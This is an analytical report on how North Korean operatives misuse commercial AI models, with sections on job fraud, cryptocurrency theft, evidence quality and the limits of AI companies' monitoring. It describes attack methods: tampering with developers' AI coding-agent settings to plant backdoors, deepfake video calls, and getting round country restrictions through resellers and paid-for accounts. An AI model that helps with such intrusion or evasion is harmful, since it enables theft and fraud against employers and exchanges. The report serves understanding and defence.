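# How sanctioned states use commercial AI models for revenue and intrusion

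## Why do sanctioned states want commercial AI models?

Since early 2024, AI companies have published accounts of how people working for states under international sanctions use their products. Sanctions are limits on trade, finance and travel that governments place on another state to make it change its policies. North Korea is under some of the heaviest, imposed by the United Nations, the United States and US allies. Its operatives have used models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to get remote jobs under false names, prepare thefts of cryptocurrency (digital money that moves between users without a bank) and write messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. The same accounts also cover Iran and Russia. Russia faces a narrower set of sanctions, and none from the UN Security Council, where it holds a veto.

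Companies run commercial AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and provide access through accounts they can monitor and close. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Much of what the public knows about sanctioned states' use of AI concerns commercial models, because companies can observe how those are used.

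### What sanctions took away

The U.S. Treasury describes the purpose of sanctions as "not to punish, but to bring about a positive change in behavior" in its March 2026 press release *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. (DPRK is the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or North Korea.) In North Korea's case, that behaviour is building nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The UN Security Council passed ten sanctions resolutions against the country between 2006 and 2017, and the last few targeted its income as a whole.

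In August 2017 the UN Security Council banned North Korea from exporting coal, its largest source of foreign revenue, along with iron, lead and seafood. American officials estimated that the country earned about $3 billion a year from exports and expected the ban to cut that by more than $1 billion, according to a fact sheet reprinted in The Washington Times (2017). That December the Council capped the country's imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year and called for the return of North Koreans earning money abroad (United Nations, *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2017). Washington had estimated that nearly 100,000 such workers brought in over $500 million a year, the South China Morning Post reported.

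Many of those workers never went home, or others replaced them. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 labourers are abroad and that they earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Programming pays far more than ordinary labour. A North Korean labourer in Russia generates about $7,500 a year in wages. The team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) reports that a North Korean programmer posted overseas averages $10,000 a month. Programmers also don't need a visa for the employer's country, and several hundred of them work from inside North Korea.

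In its IT-worker scheme, North Korea places remote workers in foreign companies under false or stolen identities and takes most of their wages. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the scheme's growth to sanctions, which reduced the state's older sources of foreign currency and led it to rely more on disguised workers.

Cryptocurrency theft has a similar history. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team says North Korea turned to it in about 2017, when the economy was deteriorating, sanctions were tightening, and the cryptocurrency industry was growing fast with weak security and little regulation. Sanctions probably explain only part of this shift. North Korean hackers had already taken $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and the country's main foreign intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau,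 formed its specialised cryptocurrency team after other units had succeeded against ordinary banks. Sanctions gave North Korea more reason to use its existing hacking skills to raise money.

Both trades require passing for somebody else in a foreign language and writing software, and AI models help with both at low cost. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center published on behalf of several governments, lists clumsy machine translation in a job profile as a warning sign for employers. It adds that North Koreans may use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to produce convincing profiles, so a sign that employers have relied on for years is becoming less useful.

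### How much money, and how anyone knows

The usual estimate of the IT-worker scheme's 2024 revenue is $800 million. This matches the top of the range given by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea. The team's 2025 report says the workers "likely earned around $350-800 million", a modest decrease from 2023. The U.S. Treasury quotes "nearly $800 million" and leaves out the lower end.

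The monitoring team attributes the range to "MSMT Participating State information", meaning that one or more of the eleven governments supplied it, and gives no method. The team's other figures allow a rough check. It counts 1,000 to 2,000 IT workers outside North Korea in early 2025 and 450 to 1,200 inside, and thinks those inside may earn about as much as those abroad. If each worker earned $10,000 a month, the total would be $174 million to $384 million a year, the top of which barely reaches the published range. To bring in $800 million, 3,200 workers would have to earn nearly $21,000 a month each.

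The team calls its count of North Korean IT workers conservative, and it describes one manager in Russia who set his workers monthly targets of $3,500 to $100,000. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Wages of North Korean overseas IT workers seized to fund Govt* reports that an earlier UN panel put overseas pay at $15,000 to $60,000 a month. But Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year* gives the same panel's estimate of the total as $250 million to $600 million a year from about 4,000 workers. That is at most $12,500 a month each, which is below the panel's own pay range. It seems safe to assume that the workers bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with $800 million as the ceiling.

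The individual cases that governments document involve much smaller sums. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026) covers sanctions the Treasury imposed in October 2026. The largest sums it lists involved a Russian intermediary who had converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency for North Korean officials since January 2025, as well as at least $1.25 million in other currency. Estimating a national total from cases of this size requires either extrapolation or secret intelligence.

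Estimates of stolen cryptocurrency are more reliable, because most cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger of every transfer. Investigators can see how much left a victim's wallet and trace where it went, but deciding who stole it takes judgement. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team worked with Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, and Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and counted only thefts it could attribute to North Korea "with a high degree of certainty". The totals were $1.19 billion for 2024 and $1.65 billion for the first nine months of 2025, when most of the money came from a single exchange, Bybit. The US State Department later raised the 2025 total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). These totals use the cryptocurrency's value on the day of the theft, and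 the thieves lose some of it to fees, brokers and seizures before they can spend it.

The team estimates that theft made up about a third of North Korea's foreign currency revenue in 2024. That implies a total of around $3.6 billion, with IT workers supplying between a tenth and a little over a fifth. Arms sales and other trade with Russia brought in much of the rest. By this estimate, North Korea probably earned more in 2024 than it did before the Council's major sanctions of 2016 and 2017.

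The United States and ten partner governments formed the monitoring team in October 2024, after Russia had vetoed the renewal of the UN's own panel of experts. *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026) reports that Pyongyang calls the team a US-backed body with no lawful standing. The complaint about the team's membership is fair, but the UN panel had Chinese and Russian members, and its estimated range for IT workers overlaps heavily with the team's. The panel's sourcing had the same weakness as the team's. It published two much-quoted estimates, that cyber activity yields half of North Korea's foreign currency and pays for 40 percent of its weapons programmes, and DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program* reports that each came from one unnamed member state.

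### Ways to reach a model

How much an AI company can learn about a user depends on how that user reaches the model.

The simplest way to use a commercial model is through a chat account, which a person opens with an email address or phone number and uses on a web page or in an app. The company sees the conversations, the sign-up details, any payment and the network address, and it can compare these with other accounts over weeks or months.

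A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The AI company knows who pays and can usually read the requests. But if the customer has built a product on the model, the requests come from the customer's servers, and the AI company may not be able to see who is using the product. Some business customers also have zero data retention, which means the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Investigators then have few records to check if they become suspicious later.

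Coding agents are programs that read files, write code and run commands on the user's computer, calling the model at each step. They send much of what they find to the company that provides the model as context, so operators may reveal more about a project than they would in a chat. But misuse is hard to recognize because the work arrives in many small steps, most of which look like ordinary software development.

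Finally, some intermediaries resell access to models. Large cloud providers do this with the developer's permission and keep their own customer records. Others resell access without permission or with stolen credentials, so the AI company sees only the reseller's account or the theft victim's.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict service to lists of supported countries. None of the three offers its models in North Korea, Iran, Russia or mainland China. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused service to companies controlled by owners in unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. For North Korea, the law leaves American firms almost no choice. They may not deal with people under blocking sanctions, and the U.S. Treasury can impose civil penalties under strict liability, so a firm can be fined even if it didn't know who its customer was.

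The exclusion of China may matter more in practice than that of North Korea. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team places 1,000 to 1,500 of the IT workers in China and 150 to 300 in Russia, with only a few dozen in Laos and Africa. The lists therefore formally exclude nearly the whole workforce, but the companies' own reports of North Korean accounts show that some workers still get access.

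### Who reports, and what they can see

AI companies write their threat reports from their own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect. The logs show what an account holder asked for, when, and what the model answered. The companies seldom see what happened next, such as whether a phishing message was sent, whether anyone fell for it, or whether the code ran. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that the people the company catches combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. Each company therefore sees only part of an operation. It also chooses which cases to publish, knows nothing about the accounts it failed to notice, and has an interest in looking vigilant.

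Security firms and police start with an infected computer, an attacker's server or a seized laptop. This evidence can show what an operator built and whom it harmed, but it shows AI use only when something specific survives, such as a saved conversation or a login. Without that, investigators sometimes infer AI use from the style of the code or prose. Style is weaker evidence than a saved conversation or a login, since people also write tidy comments and fluent English.

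Governments can draw on all of this and add intelligence, bank records and testimony. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, describes the monitoring team's 2025 document as a mixture of government submissions, private-sector intelligence and open sources, and rates it among the most comprehensive overviews available. When a report uses intelligence, readers cannot trace a claim back to its origin. Advisories, which are meant to warn employers and banks, tend to be vague about AI. In October 2026 the Treasury wrote of "emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence tools", a phrase that leaves open which tools and what they did.

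The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team draws on different kinds of evidence in its short passage on AI. It writes that North Korean actors used OpenAI's tools to debug code and research cryptocurrency, based on activity that OpenAI itself observed. It also reports that two hacking groups obtained ChatGPT accounts and that one of them acquired accounts with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in 2025. For the DeepSeek accounts, it cites only information from a participating government. Having an account does not show that a group used it in a theft.

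The hedging words in these documents make claims of different strength. "Suspected" means the author believes a link is real but hasn't proven it. Mandiant uses it for two job-seekers it detected in 2024 who showed the marks of the scheme. "Consistent with" is weaker, meaning only that the evidence fits North Korea, and it may fit others equally well. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 percent, but companies share no such scale. The monitoring team claims "high confidence" in its findings in general, but the term describes the quality of the evidence, not the precision of the findings. The top of the team's range for IT-worker income is more than double the bottom.

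### One group, several names

Investigators rarely know at first who is behind an intrusion. They group tools, servers and habits that seem to belong together into a threat cluster, which they name and treat as one actor. Each company works from its own victims and data, so each decides for itself what belongs in a cluster and what to call it.

The group that the FBI blames for the thefts from the exchanges Bybit and DMM Bitcoin has several names. American agencies call it TraderTraitor. Microsoft calls it Jade Sleet, using "Sleet" for every North Korean group. Mandiant calls it UNC4899, where "UNC" marks a cluster that its analysts have not yet assigned to a known actor. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team treats all three as one group working under the 110 Research Institute, a unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau.

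The boundaries between groups also change. Analysts used to describe a single bank-robbing group, called APT38 or Bluenoroff, which the team now considers two groups, TraderTraitor and CryptoCore. "Lazarus Group", the name most newspapers use, has at some point referred to almost every North Korean hacking unit. So anyone who counts North Korean groups across several companies' reports will probably count some twice, and an old report on APT38 may be about either of its successors.

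## How do North Korean IT workers use AI models to get and keep jobs?

North Korean IT workers were getting remote jobs under false names before ChatGPT existed. Court cases and official notices describe the work involved, and the workers now use AI models for much of it.

### How the scheme works

A worker first needs an identity that an employer will accept. Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv sold stolen American identities to North Koreans, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*. Other workers forge documents or find someone willing to help. A July 2026 alert from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and its partner governments describes people in third countries who supply pictures of identity documents so that a North Korean can open an account on a freelance platform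 and do the work. These stand-ins may also take the job interview or meet the client in person.

A new remote employee usually receives a company laptop by post. The worker gives an address in the employer's country, where a facilitator receives the laptop, keeps it running and sets it up for the worker to control from abroad. To the employer, the worker appears to be logging in from an American home. Prosecutors call a house full of these machines a laptop farm. Fortune (2025) reports that Christina Chapman, who ran one, charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help. Facilitators in the United States have also opened bank accounts for workers, set up front companies and attended video interviews in a worker's place, according to a July notice from the FBI (2025). Only some facilitators know whom they are helping.

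In April 2026 the Justice Department announced prison sentences for two New Jersey men, nine years for Kejia Wang and seven years and eight months for Zhenxing Wang. According to the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the men and their partners used the identities of more than 80 Americans to place workers at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. Kejia Wang managed at least five facilitators, who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. North Korea made more than $5 million, and the six US facilitators shared nearly $700,000.

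That is about $50,000 per company over nearly four years, well under one year's pay for an American software developer, so many of the jobs were probably short, part-time or badly paid. A worker who lasts a year brings in far more than one who is fired after a month, so AI help with the daily work could be worth as much to North Korea as help with the application.

The wages then have to reach North Korea. The Wangs collected them through shell companies with no staff or business of their own, and sent much of the money abroad. Other workers ask to be paid in cryptocurrency, or have the employer pay into a third person's bank account, and that person keeps a fee and forwards the rest.

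On 12 March 2026 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned six people and two companies for their roles in the IT worker scheme. One company, Amnokgang Technology Development Company, is North Korean and manages teams of IT workers overseas. Nguyen Quang Viet, who runs the other company, in Vietnam, converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025, including earnings of Amnokgang's workers. The Treasury also sanctioned Yun Song Guk, who led a group of freelancers in Boten, Laos, and two men who helped him with payments and contracts. Yun had several dozen transactions with one of the men, totaling just over $70,000. The sanctions freeze any property that those sanctioned have in the United States, and foreign banks that knowingly handle large transactions for them risk losing access to the American banking system.

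Some workers also steal from their employers. In early 2024, an overseas member of the Wang network opened files at a Californian defence contractor and took technical data whose export the United States restricts. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) describes workers who held stolen code for ransom after their employers discovered them, and who sometimes published it.

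Most of the defendants who appear in American courts are facilitators. In May 2026, courts sentenced the eighth US laptop-farm host in five months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Eight other people charged in the Wang case are still at large. The court record therefore contains a lot about laptops and bank accounts but little about what the workers did at their own keyboards, where they would use AI.

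### Official warnings about AI

Governments have mostly described AI as a way for the workers to hide their identities. In January 2025 the FBI reported that workers had used AI and face-swapping software to disguise themselves in video interviews. In a joint statement published by Japan's Foreign Ministry that August, the United States, Japan and South Korea named AI tools and foreign facilitators as ways the workers conceal their identities and locations. The July 2026 alert again links AI with hiding identities, and adds that it helps the workers expand around the world.

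The FBI's July 2025 notice lists help with buying and funding AI models among the services that facilitators in the United States provide. An account that an American pays for looks American to the AI company, so this may be one way that people in excluded countries get access.

The two FBI notices and the 2026 alert do not name a model or estimate how many workers use one. Baker McKenzie, a law firm that tracks sanctions, notes that the 2026 alert restates methods from earlier advisories. Its main new feature may be the number of countries that signed it. CP24 (2026) lists eleven, the same ones that make up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. North Korea's Foreign Ministry called the warning "a stereotyped political accusation" and pointed to America's own cyber forces, according to The Star's *North Korea condemns US and allies' cyber threat warning* (2026).

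The advice to employers is more specific, and most of it concerns things a language model can't supply. The FBI suggests fingerprinting or drug-testing new staff in person, confirming earlier jobs and degrees directly with the employer or university, and sending equipment only to the address on the person's identity document. It also recommends comparing the bank details of all staff, because one facilitator's account may receive several workers' pay. In video interviews, it suggests asking candidates to point the camera out of the window and describe the area, and to wave a hand in front of their face, which may make AI-generated video glitch. Better software may since have made the hand-waving test less effective.

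The 2026 alert adds warning signs for freelance platforms, such as several accounts that share one identity document or an account that logs impossibly long hours. Clients should be wary of someone who charges below the market rate, refuses video calls, or seems to be a different person at different times of day.

Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, warn in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) that employers must balance these checks against discrimination, immigration, employment and privacy law. Rejecting every applicant with a Korean name would probably be illegal, and it would not screen out workers using stolen American identities.

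### OpenAI's two cases

AI companies can be more specific than governments about how the workers use models, because they see the workers' requests. *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (OpenAI, February 2025) describes accounts whose users sought help at every step of the hiring process. They produced résumés, online profiles and cover letters for invented applicants, often tailored to a particular job advertisement. They also invented people to give the applicants references, and wrote social media posts to recruit real people who would host laptops or lend their identities for background checks.

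During interviews, the users appear to have asked ChatGPT for answers to technical and personal questions. OpenAI saw no use of its tools for live speech. After they appeared to have been hired, they used the model to write code, fix technical problems and message colleagues. They also asked for cover stories for avoiding video calls, working odd hours or logging in from countries their employers didn't allow.

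OpenAI banned dozens of accounts but could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. It linked them to North Korea because they behaved like the IT workers Microsoft and Google had described. That inference could be wrong, and OpenAI called the scheme only "potentially connected to North Korea".

The match is still fairly persuasive because the combination of behaviours is unusual. Many people polish a résumé with ChatGPT, but far fewer also invent referees, look for Americans to host laptops and prepare excuses for logging in from the wrong country. However, a criminal gang with no tie to North Korea could do all of this for the wages, and its logs would look much the same as those OpenAI describes.

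OpenAI's second case study titled *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), published in June, covers what appeared to be several related campaigns. In February OpenAI had seen people build false applicants by hand, but by June users were trying to automate the work. They tried to generate résumés in bulk from job descriptions and stock profiles, with consistent work histories, education and references. They also asked about building software to track the applications.

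OpenAI thought it had found two kinds of user. Core operators ran the automation, researched how to make company laptops appear to be in the right country, and drafted advertisements for helpers. Other users, possibly contractors, completed application tasks and wrote messages asking the core operators about their pay and which false applicant to use. Some evidence suggested that people in Africa posed as job applicants. The operators were also recruiting people in North America to run laptops.

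In its full June report, OpenAI presents the contractors as a possibility and repeats that it could not determine anyone's nationality or location. If OpenAI is right about the contractors, a ChatGPT account in a North Korean operation might not belong to a North Korean. The number of accounts is therefore not a reliable count of workers, and a user's location or language may point to the wrong country.

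OpenAI also could not tell how well the campaigns worked, and neither case study gives the number of jobs won or wages paid.

### What Anthropic's accounts did

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a larger case, with less doubt about who was behind it. Anthropic started from public reporting and intelligence shared by other organisations, and attributed "a large number of accounts" to North Korean operatives. It did not give the exact number or say when the accounts were active.

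Anthropic divides the operation into four phases. In the first, workers used Claude to create a persona, with a career history, a portfolio of projects and enough cultural knowledge to sound authentic. In the second, they used it for applications and interviews, including live coding tests. In the third, once hired, they used it to write software, answer colleagues and respond to criticism of their code. The fourth phase is revenue, for which Anthropic cites FBI estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than describing any use of Claude.

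The report also includes a table of what the accounts used Claude for, which is the closest thing to a measurement in any of these disclosures. Frontend development (building the part of a website or app that users see) made up 61% of activity, general programming and scripting 26%, interview preparation 10%, and backend development (building the part that runs on servers) 3%.

Programming accounts for 90% of the use in the table. Separately, Anthropic estimates that about 80% of the use was consistent with active employment. Only a small part of the activity it recorded was people trying to get a job, whereas official warnings focus on fake faces and forged profiles.

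The two figures don't fit together exactly, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either. If all the job-related use was programming, another 10% of activity was programming for some other purpose, perhaps coding tests or portfolio projects. But the table has no row for writing to colleagues, which Anthropic describes at length, or for inventing personas or writing résumés. Anthropic may have counted these under other headings or left them out. It also doesn't say whether the percentages count conversations, messages or volume of text. A cautious reading is that a large majority of the use was for work and about a tenth was for interviews.

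Job applications can matter a great deal even if they make up a small share of the workers' AI use, because a worker needs a convincing application to get hired. A good application takes an afternoon, while the job may require help every day for months, so programming would dominate the log of any worker who got hired. The workers may also use different companies' models for different tasks. OpenAI's June case is mostly about applications, but OpenAI publishes no percentages to compare with Anthropic's.

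### Can the workers do the job without AI?

Anthropic says its most striking finding about North Korean IT workers is their "complete dependency on AI to function in technical roles." North Korea used to train these workers for years at its best universities, which probably limited how many it could send out. Anthropic argues that Claude and other models have effectively removed this limit. Elsewhere in the report, it more cautiously describes an "apparent dependency" and workers who "appear unable" to do basic tasks.

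The evidence is what the account holders asked. Some asked how to check whether a common programming language was installed, how to use an ordinary email program, or what a smiley meant. Anthropic labels its printed examples as simulated, so they illustrate the requests without reproducing them. Even so, an engineer who needs to ask such things probably lacks the skills for the job, and Anthropic has good grounds for thinking that some of these people did.

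The evidence for calling the workers' dependence on AI "complete" is weaker, because an AI company sees only the tasks that people bring to its model. A competent programmer who gives Claude the tedious parts of a web page and writes the rest himself still leaves a log full of requests for help. Many ordinary programmers would now look dependent if judged by their logs alone.

The sample probably also over-represents the weakest workers. Those who need little help send fewer requests, and those who use another company's model, or none, don't appear in Anthropic's logs. Some people in the logs may not have been trained IT workers either. If OpenAI was right about contractors, someone the core group paid to fill in applications might know very little programming. Anthropic does not discuss this possibility.

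Other sources describe a more skilled workforce. According to the July 2026 alert, the workers "often possess high-level skills in IT-related work". A Fortune article describes thousands of North Korean men who trained in information technology and also use AI to fabricate work. In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a US government advisory cited by the Justice Department reported that individual workers had earned up to $300,000 a year. The Wang network had also started placing workers before ChatGPT's release.

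A more modest version of Anthropic's claim, that AI lets North Korea add less capable people to a core of skilled ones, still seems quite plausible. If this had happened on a large scale, the scheme's income should have grown. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's estimate for 2024 can't show whether it did, because the estimate is rough and covers a period before most of the AI disclosures.

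A better test of the workers' dependence on Claude would be whether they kept their jobs after Anthropic banned their accounts. Those who could not do the work without it should have lost their jobs within weeks, unless they switched to another model. Anthropic does not report what happened to them, and it may have no way of finding out.

Two other parts of the claim go beyond what an AI company can see. Anthropic writes that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies, the 500 largest in the US by revenue, but attributes this to public reporting. The Wang case confirms that North Korean workers have held jobs at many such companies, but nothing public connects those jobs with the people in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also writes that the work satisfied employers, which only the employers would know. Anthropic could see the code that Claude produced and perhaps some feedback that users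 pasted in.

Anthropic suggests that AI now "likely" lets each worker hold several jobs at once. This would raise income even if the workers were already skilled, and it may be the more important effect. But Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs each worker holds, and workers could hold more than one job before AI.

### Evidence from 2026

In March, Microsoft (2026) published the year's most detailed account of how North Korean IT workers use AI to get hired, stay hired and then misuse their access. Microsoft calls the workers Jasper Sleet, and it dated their use of AI to 2024 in an earlier report, *Jasper Sleet*.

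Much of this matches what OpenAI and Anthropic had seen. The workers asked AI tools for lists of names that suited a chosen nationality, and used them to extract the required skills from job advertisements. Once employed, they used AI to translate messages, answer technical questions and keep a consistent tone across emails and chats. Microsoft notes that many employees use AI the same way in their daily work, but without the intent to deceive. This similarity helps explain why such use is hard to recognise, and is also a reason to doubt that many routine requests are proof of incompetence.

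Microsoft also reports that workers used AI tools other than chatbots. They used a face-swapping app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished portraits for résumés, and voice-changing software to hide their accents in interviews. Microsoft reproduces two résumés, under different names, that carry versions of the same photograph with different backgrounds. An employer or investigator could check these images, unlike a company's description of its private logs. Microsoft does not say which AI services received the text requests or how it learned of those requests.

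By March 2026 Microsoft had disrupted "thousands of accounts associated with fraudulent IT worker activity". It does not describe them as AI accounts, so the number can't be compared with the dozens of accounts that OpenAI banned. Microsoft reports that people still make the important decisions in operations like these. It had seen early experiments with AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, but had not yet seen them used at scale.

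Court documents from 2026 add very little about AI. The Justice Department's April announcement on the Wang case mentions AI only when describing a victim, the defence contractor, which develops AI-powered equipment. The workers may still have used AI. Their scheme ran for almost two years after ChatGPT's release, and prosecutors did not need to prove AI use to convict the defendants of fraud and money laundering.

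Anthropic's next large collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers accounts the company had acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. The only example in its section on scams and fraud is a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles. The lack of a North Korean case is weak evidence that the IT workers had stopped using Claude, because Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel activity across the whole report, and North Korean job fraud was no longer new by then.

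## Have AI models helped North Korea steal cryptocurrency?

North Korea earns more from stealing cryptocurrency than from its IT workers' wages, but there is less evidence about what AI contributes to the thefts. Google has seen North Korean hackers use its Gemini model to prepare for theft, and investigators have found AI-made material in successful attacks. The evidence is weakest for the largest theft, in which hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026.

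### North Korean hackers on Gemini

The most direct evidence comes from Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), which describes UNC1069, a suspected North Korean group that targets cryptocurrency firms. The group asked Gemini about cryptocurrency in general and about where wallets, the programs that control users' coins, store their data on users' computers. It also had Gemini write messages to deceive people. Some were in Spanish, including excuses and requests to reschedule meetings, and Google thinks this helped the group reach targets whose language it didn't speak well.

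According to Google, UNC1069 then tried to get Gemini to write code for stealing cryptocurrency and a fake software-update notice meant to steal passwords. Google says it disabled the account, but it doesn't say whether Gemini produced anything that worked or whether anyone lost money.

There is good evidence that a North Korean group wanted an AI model's help with theft and got some help, at least with research and writing. Google compared this activity to misuse it had described in January 2025, which made attackers more productive but didn't give them new abilities. OpenAI reported similar use by North Korean accounts in February 2025.

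Google's report also briefly covers UNC4899, which the monitoring team equates with TraderTraitor. The FBI blames TraderTraitor for the Binance theft and for taking $1.5 billion from Bybit in February 2025. UNC4899 used Gemini to develop code, research how to exploit software flaws and improve its tools. Google thought the group was probably preparing attacks on web browsers and on edge devices, such as the firewalls between a company's network and the internet. Google disabled this group's accounts too.

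If the monitoring team has matched the names correctly, North Korea's most successful thieves were using a commercial AI model a year before the Binance theft. This makes it more likely they were still using one in 2026. But Google doesn't connect the accounts to any particular theft or explain how it identified their owners.

### Traces at cryptocurrency firms

By autumn 2026 Google was also calling UNC1069 Midnight Neptune, and SecurityWeek reports that Google saw the group using AI in more and more of its work. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), released on 16 November, covers a series of intrusions at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe that Google tentatively attributes to the group.

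According to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026), the hackers posed as recruiters, invited employees to fake video meetings and persuaded them to run malicious software. The hackers then tampered with the victims' AI coding assistants. When employees next used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they unknowingly let in a backdoor, a hidden program that gives an intruder lasting access.

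This misuse differs from UNC1069's requests to Gemini because the hackers exploited the access that developers give a coding agent on their computers. They didn't need Claude to write or plan anything, and another trusted program with the same access might have worked as well. Anthropic would also have had little reason to suspect these accounts, since their users were real customers doing their jobs.

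Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, presents the campaign as an evolution in Pyongyang's weaponisation of generative AI. That seems right if it means that AI tools have become worth attacking, but the tampering does not prove that an AI model made the hackers more capable.

Separate evidence indicates that the hackers used AI themselves. CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026) says that the false recruiters' profile pictures carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies an image as AI-generated. The watermark is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on an analyst's sense of what AI work looks like. Google also judged that language models had probably written some of the scripts used in the break-ins, but this is weaker evidence because it rests only on an assessment of the code.

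CoinLab adds that Google named no victims and gave no sum stolen. The intrusions might have led to large thefts, small ones or none.

In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported another case in which an AI coding tool and North Korean malware appeared together. Researchers at the security firm ReversingLabs found that an automated cryptocurrency trading program contained a malicious software package, which gave attackers access to users' wallets. The code change that added the package listed Anthropic's Claude Opus model as a co-author, so Claude had apparently helped write the change. The label doesn't show who was using Claude. It could have been an attacker, or a developer who didn't know the package was dangerous.

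Google's November report also describes a server that hosted an AI system for finding software flaws and attacking them automatically. No public evidence connects the server to the North Korean intrusions, though some coverage described both in the same article. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that Google attributed the system to Russian speakers because of comments in its code, but did not name a group or state. Stolen data on the server appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites.

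Accounts of what that system did also differ, though neither is evidence about North Korea. Otto writes that Google believes the system carried out a whole attack without human direction. EconoTimes reports that Google was describing what the system was set up to do and had not verified that this copy did it.

### Fake video calls

The Justice Department (2026) announced on 12 November that it was acting against FaceStealer, a scheme that had stolen more than $400 million in 18 months. That is the largest sum tied to an operation in which officials say the thieves used AI. The FBI seized the online infrastructure behind the scheme. The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) links it to the cluster that Google calls UNC1069.

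The hackers take over a victim's messaging accounts and invite the victim's contacts to a video call. The contacts see a face they know on what looks like Zoom or Microsoft Teams. The call then appears to have a technical fault, and the supposed repair installs malware that steals cryptocurrency.

Much of this works without AI. The familiar face is often real, because the hackers secretly record people through their webcams and show the footage to those people's friends and colleagues. The FBI seized more than 900 such recordings, according to *The 6 stages of FaceStealer* (Matthews, 2026). The hackers use AI when they have no footage of the person they want to imitate. The Justice Department says they use "super intelligence (SI)", apparently its term for AI, to make deepfakes of well-known people in the cryptocurrency industry.

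The department says that the deepfakes make the scheme "even more effective", but not by how much. If most victims saw real footage of a friend, deepfakes may account for only a small part of the $400 million. But a deepfake of a famous investor could have fooled the first person in a chain, whose contacts the hackers then robbed using real recordings. A count of victims by type of video would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

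The deepfakes may also have been made without the commercial AI models that Google and OpenAI monitor. Google had already seen UNC1069 use deepfake images and videos to spread malware in 2025, and described this separately from the group's use of Gemini. Anyone can download deepfake software and run it privately, so closing chatbot accounts might not have affected this part of the scheme.

### The theft from Binance

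On or around 29 October 2026, hackers took $6.36 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange, in 20 minutes. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) gives these figures, citing Bloomberg. Two days later the FBI blamed TraderTraitor. Binance and the tracing companies TRM Labs and Chainalysis also pointed to the group.

In its first account of the break-in, Binance said the hackers had apparently compromised a software engineer's laptop, which let them reach the systems that process withdrawals. The company also mentioned "additional points of breach", according to Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026). By 13 November, The Hacker News had referred readers to Binance's later disclosure about fake job interviews.

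Fake interviews would fit North Korean hackers' past methods. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, told Bloomberg that the hackers commonly lure exchange engineers into fake interviews and trick them into installing malicious code. Language models could help by writing a recruiter's messages or preparing technical questions. But fake interviews alone are poor evidence of AI use, because people can run them without it.

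Cryptocurrency platforms froze about $2.7 billion of the stolen money. By 12 November, the Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of it, according to *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). A senior official said the department had helped to halt "about half" of the theft, though $2.7 billion is closer to 43 percent. The thieves could still move the remaining $3.6 billion or so.

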